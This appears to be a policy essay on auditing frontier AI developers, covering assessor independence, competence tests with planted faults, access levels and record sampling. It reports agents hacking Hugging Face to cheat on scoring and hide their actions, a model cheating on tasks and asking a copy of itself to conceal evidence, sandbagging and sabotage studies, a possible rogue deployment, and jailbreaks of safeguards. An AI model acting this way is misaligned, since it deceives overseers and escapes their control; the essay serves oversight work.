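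The investigators' questions covered which models took part, what their instructions were, and how they reasoned, cooperated and hid their actions. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans for repair. The investigators could therefore say little about what OpenAI should have done, though they could describe the agents' actions in detail.

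For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, rather than the two days originally planned. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back, and the total grew to about 1,300. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

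METR could check for itself whether the records were complete. It drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on their main message board. This check resembles comparing gel purchases with implants, which TÜV Rheinland never did.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

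The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran the same model. METR noticed that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied. An assessor in this position should repeat at least a sample of the analysis with another company's model, and should get permission for this before starting.

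METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed METR to publish 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR did not see OpenAI's account of the incident before publication.

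METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and it admitted that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called METR and Redwood independent research firms. "Independent" is a fair description of who paid them, but it does not show how much control OpenAI kept.

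A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for this, and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The comparison is apt because crash investigators have legal powers and don't need to be invited. But METR's 91 pages contained plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, so its ties to the company did not stop it from publishing criticism. The narrow scope probably harmed the public more than any softened wording did.

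### A government test before release

In autumn 2024, the UK and US institutes ran their first joint test of an unreleased model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long obsolete, but the institutes published an unusually full account of the test.

The UK and US institutes examined four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests, and the UK kept some of its test questions private. In the American cyberattack exercises, the model solved 32.5% of the challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Both institutes could routinely get round the model's built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

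The institutes' civil servants, who had no fee at stake, found a real weakness in the model. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October but didn't tell the public until 19 November, so for four weeks customers didn't know about the weakness. The institutes called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Neither had the power to delay the release.

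### The developer's control over publication

Developers' control over what METR publishes has varied a lot. The terms were strictest when METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR made 17 recommendations within a scope that OpenAI kept narrow, and had to submit its public summary for OpenAI's approval (METR, 2025). The terms were looser for the joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

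| Engagement | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Approval of METR's post |
| First sabotage review, October 2025 | Review under a non-disclosure agreement, informally understood to cover only confidential information |
| Claude Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Redaction, plus a general veto that Anthropic did not use |
| Four-company assessment, 2026 | Redaction and silent withdrawal, but no approval of the final report |
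| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information |

The trend is encouraging, but silent withdrawal can do as much damage as a veto. Suppose six developers join an assessment and two leave when they see where it is heading. The public then reads about four developers with tolerable results and doesn't learn that two others withdrew. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims about the four companies it assessed because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, which may have been good editing, but outsiders can't tell.

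A relying party can detect this kind of control by asking for the contract, or at least for written answers on whether the developer may approve, redact, delay or abandon the report. It has to ask directly because some answers may be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with developers among the subjects its confidentiality rules cover.

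The best remedy is a standard contract, and AEF-1, a standard for such engagements, could help supply one. The contract should let the developer remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and should require it to make those cuts by a fixed deadline and mark each one visibly. The assessor should announce the engagement on the day it starts. Anthropic let METR say publicly that its review of Opus 4.6 was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

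### Late disclosure: OpenAI and FrontierMath

A contract can also conceal who is paying. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the creation of the benchmark only after this announcement.

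In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, acknowledged a mistake and explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a set that OpenAI could not see.

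Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but the December score came from a different version of the model, with different settings and a different selection of problems. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, the secrecy did harm, because the mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to work on an OpenAI project and readers in December did not know to treat the score with extra caution.

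Disclosure before anyone wrote a problem would have been easy and would have fixed most of this. The promise about training should have been in writing. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists donations of $70,000 or more with their amounts and dates, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. This is a useful model for other assessors, but they should also list contracts, since a developer is more likely to commission work than to donate. Donors can also have ties to developers. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic.

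### Access and free computing

METR's *Updates* lists ten engagements between October 2025 and November 2026 that each involved a single developer, Anthropic in seven and OpenAI in three. The Hugging Face investigation brings the total to eleven, of which Anthropic accounts for 64%. If access were income, METR would be far above the accountants' 15% limit. An outsider can do this count for any assessor that publishes its work.

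This figure can mislead, because the developer that grants access most often will look the most entangled. Capping its share would punish openness. It is better to make access hard to withdraw, through a contract that covers several models or a fixed period and requires the developer to give public reasons for ending it early. The Frontier Model Forum, describing the present arrangement from the developers' side, says they choose the timing and depth of assessors' work according to what they think will produce the most useful results. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its first work with Anthropic and OpenAI informal and said it had no formal access commitments. Its engagements are more substantial now, but they still depend on developers inviting it.

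Free computing is less of a worry. METR used $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of the $71 million it had just raised, so it could probably have paid for them. But it could not have bought everything that came with the credits, such as much higher usage limits and a version of the model without its cybersecurity filters. Disclosing free computing is enough if the disclosure includes a value. *Financial Transparency*, from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists the OpenAI products MATS received in 2026 at $120,000. Assessors could publish a yearly figure like this for each developer.

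### Shares, jobs and friendships

AI developers pay many employees partly in shares, which they may keep after they leave. If a tester owns $1 million of a developer's shares and an adverse report would lower their value by 5%, the tester would lose $50,000 by writing it. The assessor can find such holdings by having everyone on the team sign a declaration before each engagement, covering their own shares, their partner's and any they have been promised. Team members with such holdings should sell them. Those who cannot, because the company is private and restricts sales, should stay off assessments of that developer and its rivals, since a bad report on one company may help another.

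People also move between developers and assessors. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the UK institute. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US institute. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI.

Former employees know where to look, and some left because they disagreed with the company. But they may have signed agreements not to criticise it. Barnes signed one and thought it had probably had some effect, mainly because Barnes wanted to be known as someone who keeps agreements. Barnes also said that many researchers had felt able to share criticism of developers only with a few trusted people. An assessor should ask every former employee about such agreements and get a written release from the developer before the work starts.

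The hope of a future job at a developer may influence assessors more than a past one, because developers pay far more than non-profits can. Job talks are private, unlike career histories, so staff should have to report any approach from a developer and step aside from assessing it while the approach is open. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between developers and assessors. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a precedent by barring a firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers has come from the audit team. A year is a reasonable start for AI, although a developer's models and methods may change so fast that inside knowledge is out of date by the end of it.

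Shared social circles are the hardest tie to detect or remedy. The safety staff of developers and assessors often trained in the same programmes, read the same forums and are friends. People can declare a partner, housemate or close friend at the developer, and should then step aside from the assessment. But a declaration form won't capture a reluctance to embarrass a friend, or assumptions the whole group shares. To counter these, the assessor can ask someone from another field, such as aviation safety or accounting, to challenge the draft, and can publish any disagreement that remains.

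### Would strict rules exclude the best people?

The field's small size is a good reason not to ban everyone who has worked at a developer from assessments, but a much weaker reason to reject rules that apply to one engagement at a time. A blanket ban would exclude everyone named above, and the remaining assessors might miss what those people would have found.

Suppose the assessor in the invented case has 20 technical staff, eight of whom once worked for a frontier developer. Three of the eight worked for the developer being assessed, but only one of them left in the past year. Two of the other five still hold shares in a rival. A blanket ban on former developer staff would remove all eight, while a one-year cooling-off period and a rule on shares would remove three. The assessor could still interview those three about how developers work.

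The rule on shares is also less costly than it sounds, since people who sell their shares keep the money and give up only any later rise in price. That rise may be large in this industry, and losing it could deter some good candidates, though nobody has measured how many. If a specialist is irreplaceable, the assessor can let that person run tests, disclose the tie in the report, and have a colleague with no such tie check the work and sign the conclusion.

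## Testing whether an assessor is competent

An assessor with no financial or personal stake can still miss a serious problem, as the SEC's examiners did with Madoff. Anyone appointing an AI assessor therefore has to find out how good the candidates are at detecting problems. It is better to test whether candidates can find known faults in a system than to rely on degrees and job titles, which are a poor guide. A convincing test needs more faults than most people would expect.

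### The skills the work needs

| Skill | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Elicitation, drawing out the best performance a model is capable of | The assessor reports that a model cannot do something when nobody asked it well enough |
| Experimental design and statistics | A lucky result or an unfair comparison passes for a finding |
| Knowledge of the hazard, such as biology or hacking | The assessor tests textbook knowledge, and cannot tell a fatal mistake in the model's answer from a trivial one |
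| Model internals, the calculations that produce a model's answers | The assessor has to take the answers at face value, or misreads the tools for looking behind them |
| Information security | The assessor overlooks ways to steal the model, or leaks the developer's secrets |
| Interviewing and examining an organisation | The assessor accepts a written policy as proof of what staff do |

Elicitation makes a large difference even when the assessor stays the same. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and not to admit them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58% when a second AI model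 helped by writing varied texts for the tested model to continue.

Tools for examining model internals can harm an investigation if the user lacks skill. One such tool, which alters a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, cut the investigator's success rate to 22.3% because the altered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

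### How one lead assessor can answer for several specialists

Hardly anyone has all six skills, and few organisations do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. For example, a large accounting firm could lead, with a small AI testing group as its subcontractor. The risk is that the lead contributes only its name while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

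The lead should be able to judge the work they sign off on, which means knowing enough about elicitation and experimental design to question any specialist's test. They can hire people with the other skills. Before testing starts, each specialist should write down which results would count as dangerous. Afterwards, each should state what their tests could have missed. The lead can then match every conclusion to its evidence and look for gaps between the specialists' areas. For example, a conventional security team might check whether anyone could steal the model while the AI specialists check how it behaves, without either checking whether an attacker could tamper with its training data.

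If a lead AI assessor overrules a specialist, as Andersen's partner did at Enron, the report should include the specialist's view and the lead's reasons for rejecting it.

### Evidence from factory audits

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) mention this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* and investigate whether the results of such audits depend on who carries them out.

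One of the world's largest factory-auditing companies gave researchers its records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The factories mostly made goods such as clothes, electronics and toys for foreign brands. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, on matters such as child labour, working hours and blocked exits.

Some auditors may have gone to worse factories than others, so the researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the year, the number of earlier audits, team size and who paid. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. Although this assignment was not random, it makes it less likely that the strictest auditors were sent wherever trouble was expected.

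| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The longest-serving member had more years at the company | More, but each extra year added less |
| The best-trained member had taken nine courses instead of two | About one more per audit |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| The team had both men and women, compared with only men | 7% more |
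| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |

The effect of experience was larger than the table suggests. In the published model, if *t* is the longest-serving member's years at the company, the expected number of violations is proportional to

exp(0.07*t* − 0.004*t*²)

A team whose longest-serving member has five years' service would thus report about a quarter more violations than a team of newcomers. The number reported stops increasing at around nine years' service.

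These are counts of the violations auditors reported, and nobody checked how many there really were. A team that reports more violations may be better at finding them, more willing to report them or just fussier. A locked exit also counts the same as missing first-aid supplies. Still, Short and colleagues give a plausible reason why experience would help auditors find more violations. Managers told them that auditors learn techniques over time, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present during the visit.

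Auditing experience helped, but familiarity with the particular factory was a slight disadvantage. An AI developer's board or regulator should therefore look for assessors who have done many assessments but few at that developer. The managers said that clients could influence who was on the team but seldom tried, so a client that chooses a firm for its reputation may be assigned whoever is available. The board or regulator should therefore also name the assessors in the contract.

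A further degree made no detectable difference, but nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree, so the study can't show that education is useless. Training courses in specific tasks, such as spotting a falsified payroll, did make a difference. Where rules require both a degree and some years of experience, as they do for the EU's medical device certifiers, the experience probably helps more.

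### Searching for a hidden objective

Credentials are weaker evidence in AI than in factory auditing, because the field is young and its methods change within months. Deliberately putting a known fault into a system is a direct test of whether an assessor can find it. The journalists who offered certifiers a dangerous fake hip implant used the same idea.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, in an AI model and challenged four teams to discover it without telling them what it was. Three of the teams found it. Sheshadri and colleagues, who adapted the method, describe how to plant such a fault. The trainers feed the model documents that describe the behaviour, instead of examples of it, and then train the model to conceal the behaviour.

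The exercise also introduced a useful technique, in which an assessor has a chat model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model has learned to conceal things when it writes as the assistant, so the message it writes as the user may reveal what its replies hide. Marks and colleagues also removed the chat format altogether and had the model continue plain text.

Three successes out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. With 95% confidence, it shows only that at least 25% of comparable teams would succeed. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result provides little evidence of how they would do on a different fault.

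Later blind exercises had mixed results:

- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team ten models, some of which were underperforming on purpose. Sending inputs and reading outputs was not enough to identify them.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an AI agent classified all five correctly in two hours. Guessing would achieve this one time in 32, but the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.
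- Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had 25 people audit 22 AI research projects, 12 of which an expert had sabotaged. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, the auditors would have been more suspicious of the sabotaged one only 59% of the time, when a coin toss would give 50%. They fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered.

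The auditors in the last exercise had 90 minutes per project, full records and AI assistance. Their experience varied, and Shenoy and colleagues think people with more background in AI safety research might do significantly better. That is possible, but an assessor who claims this advantage should have to demonstrate it.

### How many planted faults are enough

Suppose an assessor detects a proportion *p* of faults, and each fault is a separate trial. The chance of finding all *n* planted faults is *pⁿ*. A perfect score makes low values of *p* implausible, and the usual standard of 95% confidence rules out any value that would produce such a score less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that remains is

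0.05^(1/*n*)

An assessor who finds 10 out of 10 faults might still miss about a quarter of faults in the long run, because the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is 74%. Showing a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence takes 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if the assessor misses one.

| Result | Detection rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | at least 37% |
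| 9 of 10 | at least 61% |
| 10 of 10 | at least 74% |
| 29 of 29 | at least 90% |
| 45 of 46 | at least 90% |
| 59 of 59 | at least 95% |

A test that requires a perfect score on 29 faults would reject many good assessors, since one who detects 95% of faults would pass only 23% of the time. A shorter test with a lower pass mark is more practical for choosing between candidates. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, an assessor who detects 90% of faults passes 93% of the time, and one who detects half passes about 5% of the time. This test screens out most poor candidates, though it cannot prove that anyone is excellent.

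The faults must also differ from one another. If ten faults are all versions of the same hidden tendency to flatter, an assessor who knows how to detect one will find them all, so the test is closer to one trial than to ten.

#### False alarms

A test needs clean systems as well as ones with planted faults, because an assessor who calls every model dangerous would flag every faulty one. The clean systems should be mixed in at random, and the assessor should not know how many there are. If the assessor raises no false alarms on 29 clean systems, we can be about 95% confident that their false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

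The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' exercise put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more for 55% of the sabotaged projects and 35% of the honest ones. Suppose an assessor of AI models did equally well and, as in the earlier invented example, one model in five had a serious problem. A clean report would lower the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 15%. If just one project in a hundred were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of such warnings from the auditors would be correct, and people would soon ignore them.

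#### A test before hiring

The developer in the invented case has six weeks until release, which is too little time to test candidates on 29 planted faults and 29 clean models. It could still give each candidate a few days with a small set of models, some with planted faults and some clean. Ideally, the party that will rely on the findings would prepare the test, because the developer may prefer a candidate who misses faults.

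Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and the method for making them. The models are good for practice, but candidates may have already seen them, which makes them poor test material. Someone preparing a test can use the method to plant new faults.

The test should also cover paperwork. A mock safety file might describe far more test runs than the enclosed computing bill could account for, and a good candidate would ask about the difference.

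### Why success on planted faults may not carry over

How a fault is planted strongly affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. Averaged across tools, their investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. A developer could therefore more than double an assessor's success rate by testing it on the easiest combination instead of the hardest. Nobody knows which combination most closely resembles the faults that arise in ordinary training.

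A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Planted faults usually come from brief extra training on one narrow subject, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Faults that develop over months of general training may be more spread out, and so harder to find. But trainers often teach a model to hide a planted fault, and a natural fault may not be hidden in this way.

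Test-makers can plant only the faults they have thought of, so an assessor may do very well on every known type and still not know how to look for a new one. People also search harder when they know there is probably something to find. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half of the projects were sabotaged. A working assessor, by contrast, may examine clean systems for months with nothing to indicate when to stop.

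The test model may also have real problems that nobody planted, and a good assessor may report one of these instead of a planted one. The examiners should check any unexpected finding before counting it as a false alarm.

Some of these weaknesses would matter less if the same people could take many tests, but Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that a human auditor who has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise. They add that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. A planted-fault test therefore works best as a minimum requirement. Failing to find simple planted faults is a good reason to reject an assessor, but passing does not show how the assessor will do on a fault that nobody designed.

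### How far AI tools do the work

AI tools already do much of an assessor's reading, as they did in METR's Hugging Face investigation. In Shenoy and colleagues' exercise, the best AI models probably did better than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the planted flaws, compared with the auditors' 17%, even though only the auditors could run experiments. Chance may explain some of the gap because the exercise was small. People and models also found different flaws, which is a good reason to use both, but no person or model fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws.

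The tools are less useful for deciding what to test, so for now an assessor needs people who can design a test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of AI models. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

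In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well several models spot misbehaviour in the logs of AI agents. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of deliberate underperformance. But if only 100 of 10,000 logs contained deliberate underperformance, a tool with these rates would catch 80 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so about six in seven warnings would be wrong. Hall and Thompson conclude that such tools are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet suited to catching nearly every case.

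AI tools also bring errors of their own:

- They can lose evidence when they summarise. In the Anthropic exercise, the AI agent working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summary left it out for the other two. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores.
- They can excuse what they read. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes METR's account of an agent that used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. METR's first analysis tool failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second tool, asked to review the first, suggested that it might have overstated the problem.
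- They can fixate on the material they get. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of earlier test conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.
- They can refuse the job. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, would not label the logs in Hall and Thompson's test.

A second AI opinion is not enough to check the first, especially if both tools come from the same company and share tendencies. A person should read a random sample of the original records as well as those the tool flags, because flagged records can't show what the tool missed.

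An assessor can erase an AI tool's memory and test it again, which is impossible with a person. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Repeated runs on one fault show how consistent a tool is, but new faults are still needed to show how much it can find. During a real engagement, an assessor can also test the tool by adding transcripts with known misbehaviour to the ones it is reading, then publishing the share it caught. If the tool catches only 12 of 20, its failure to flag anything in the other transcripts is weak evidence that they contain no misbehaviour.

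## Settling what the assessor may see, and for how long

Even a skilled assessor will miss a problem if the developer does not let them look where it is. The contract should therefore settle what the assessor may see, who picks the records and how long the work may take. These terms also limit what the report can claim. An assessor who has only sent questions to a model for three days, for example, cannot honestly write that the model is safe.

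### What each kind of access can support

#### Access to the model

An assessor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box access, can prove that the model can do something dangerous with one working example. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

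Black-box access gives much weaker support for a claim that a model will not do something. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000. An assessor who tries 10,000 prompts at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the point that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input sets off.

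Public models usually refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block some of the answers they would give. An assessor who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model could have helped. Developers can supply a version without the refusal training, often called "helpful-only", and switch off the filters. Tests on this version support claims about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The assessor also needs the protected version to test claims about the safeguards themselves.

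Access to a model's raw chain of thought helps an assessor explain a result, for example by showing that the model failed a task on purpose. METR (2026) had both the raw reasoning and a version of the model without safeguards when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. An assessor who saw only passes and fails would have reported the higher figure. METR considered neither number robust.

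METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If future models show much less misbehavior, they may have improved or learned to hide it. According to METR, an ordinary pre-release test cannot distinguish the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Grey-box access gives the assessor a partial view inside the model or some power to change it. For example, the assessor may see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an assessor with only black-box access would need about 30,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it. An assessor who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but has to know which answer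 to look for.

Fine-tuning (training the model further on a small set of examples) can bring out abilities that prompting misses. If a dangerous ability doesn't appear even after fine-tuning, that is better evidence that the model lacks it than a test using prompts alone. Testing with fine-tuning matters most for models that customers can download or fine-tune, because an attacker could fine-tune them too.

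White-box access covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). An assessor can search the activations for patterns associated with lying, or alter them and see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. This gives the best available support for a claim that a model is not concealing something, provided the assessor can use these methods well.

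The contract should also specify which models the assessor may test, since a developer's most capable model may not be publicly available. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it had access to their most capable internal models. One conclusion, reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Tests of the public products alone could not have supported this conclusion.

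#### Access to records and people

Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. An assessor who can search the training data can check the developer's list of excluded topics instead of taking it on trust.

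An assessor can use incident logs to support claims about what has happened outside its own tests. In some of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Staff interviews can reveal whether people follow the written policies and which other records exist. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research used interviews partly to learn how OpenAI had compiled the data they were reading. The assessor should choose the interviewees from an organisation chart, because a request for volunteers may produce very few, as it did in METR's first review for Anthropic.

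An assessor who sees only the developer's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is true. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they used only the report and that Anthropic could veto publication. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so readers can see which ones they cannot check themselves.

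### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Typical duration and rough cost | What the auditor assumes | What the audit should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The developer's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
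| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The sampled areas are representative, and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff ignore |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
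| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly queries the model, including versions without filters, and reads a limited set of documents. AAL-2 adds grey-box access, samples of training logs, past incidents and interviews across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor has white-box access to every model and may examine anything. AAL-4 adds short-notice inspections of buildings and tests of the computer chips.

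Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They don't consider the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, feasible yet. AAL-3 needs constant automated monitoring and reliable records of how a developer used its computing power, with cryptographic proof of where those records came from. It also needs several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the developer, and a body to oversee them. AAL-4 needs hardware and software that can prove nobody has tampered with the logs. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

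The scale is a proposal based on practice in other industries, and Brundage and colleagues did not measure how many more problems each level catches. Its labels could also mislead on their own. AAL-1 includes some of the model's internal scores for possible next words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access, and their own scale, which covers only access, uses the similar labels AL1 to AL3. A relying party should therefore ask for the list of what the assessor saw.

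### What developers object to

The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should get only the information they need, and should first show that they can keep it secure. It wants particular protection for training data and model weights. It also says that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may depend on systems that the developer cannot safely share.

Concerns about giving assessors access are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its design, and that a malicious assessor could use a version without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. An assessor who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Assessors can also be attacked. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems,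 though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But keeping assessors out would not make developers' secrets safe, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

Most of these risks are manageable without refusing access:

- The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the assessor work on them through a controlled interface that logs every action.
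- The assessor can read sensitive records at the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, with accounts that expire.
- A few named people can see the most sensitive material while the rest of the team sees only their conclusions. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams" like this to examine each other's secrets.
- A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can run the assessor's test on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

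An assessor who works on site can lose access to the records before finishing the report. METR could not confirm how one episode in its Hugging Face report ended, because it had added the episode after leaving OpenAI's offices. An assessor should therefore have the right to return to the records while drafting. The assessor's tests also need protection, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. The contract should bar the developer from viewing, keeping or training on the tests without the assessor's consent.

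To reduce the burden on staff, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate the assessment and use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

### Why the assessor must choose the sample

An assessor can rarely read every record, so someone has to choose. Suppose a developer has 200 incident records, five of them damaging. If the assessor draws 40 at random, the chance of missing all five is

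(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) × (156/196) ≈ 0.32

so the chance of seeing at least one is about 68%. If the developer chooses the 40, the chance can be zero. Raising it to 95% would take a random sample of 90.

Even a clean random sample is modest evidence. If the assessor samples 40 of 200 records and finds none damaging, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 13 of the 200 are damaging. If only one record is damaging, the sample has a 20% chance of including it. The assessor should therefore also select some records by risk, as PCAOB inspectors do. For example, it could include every incident that staff rated severe.

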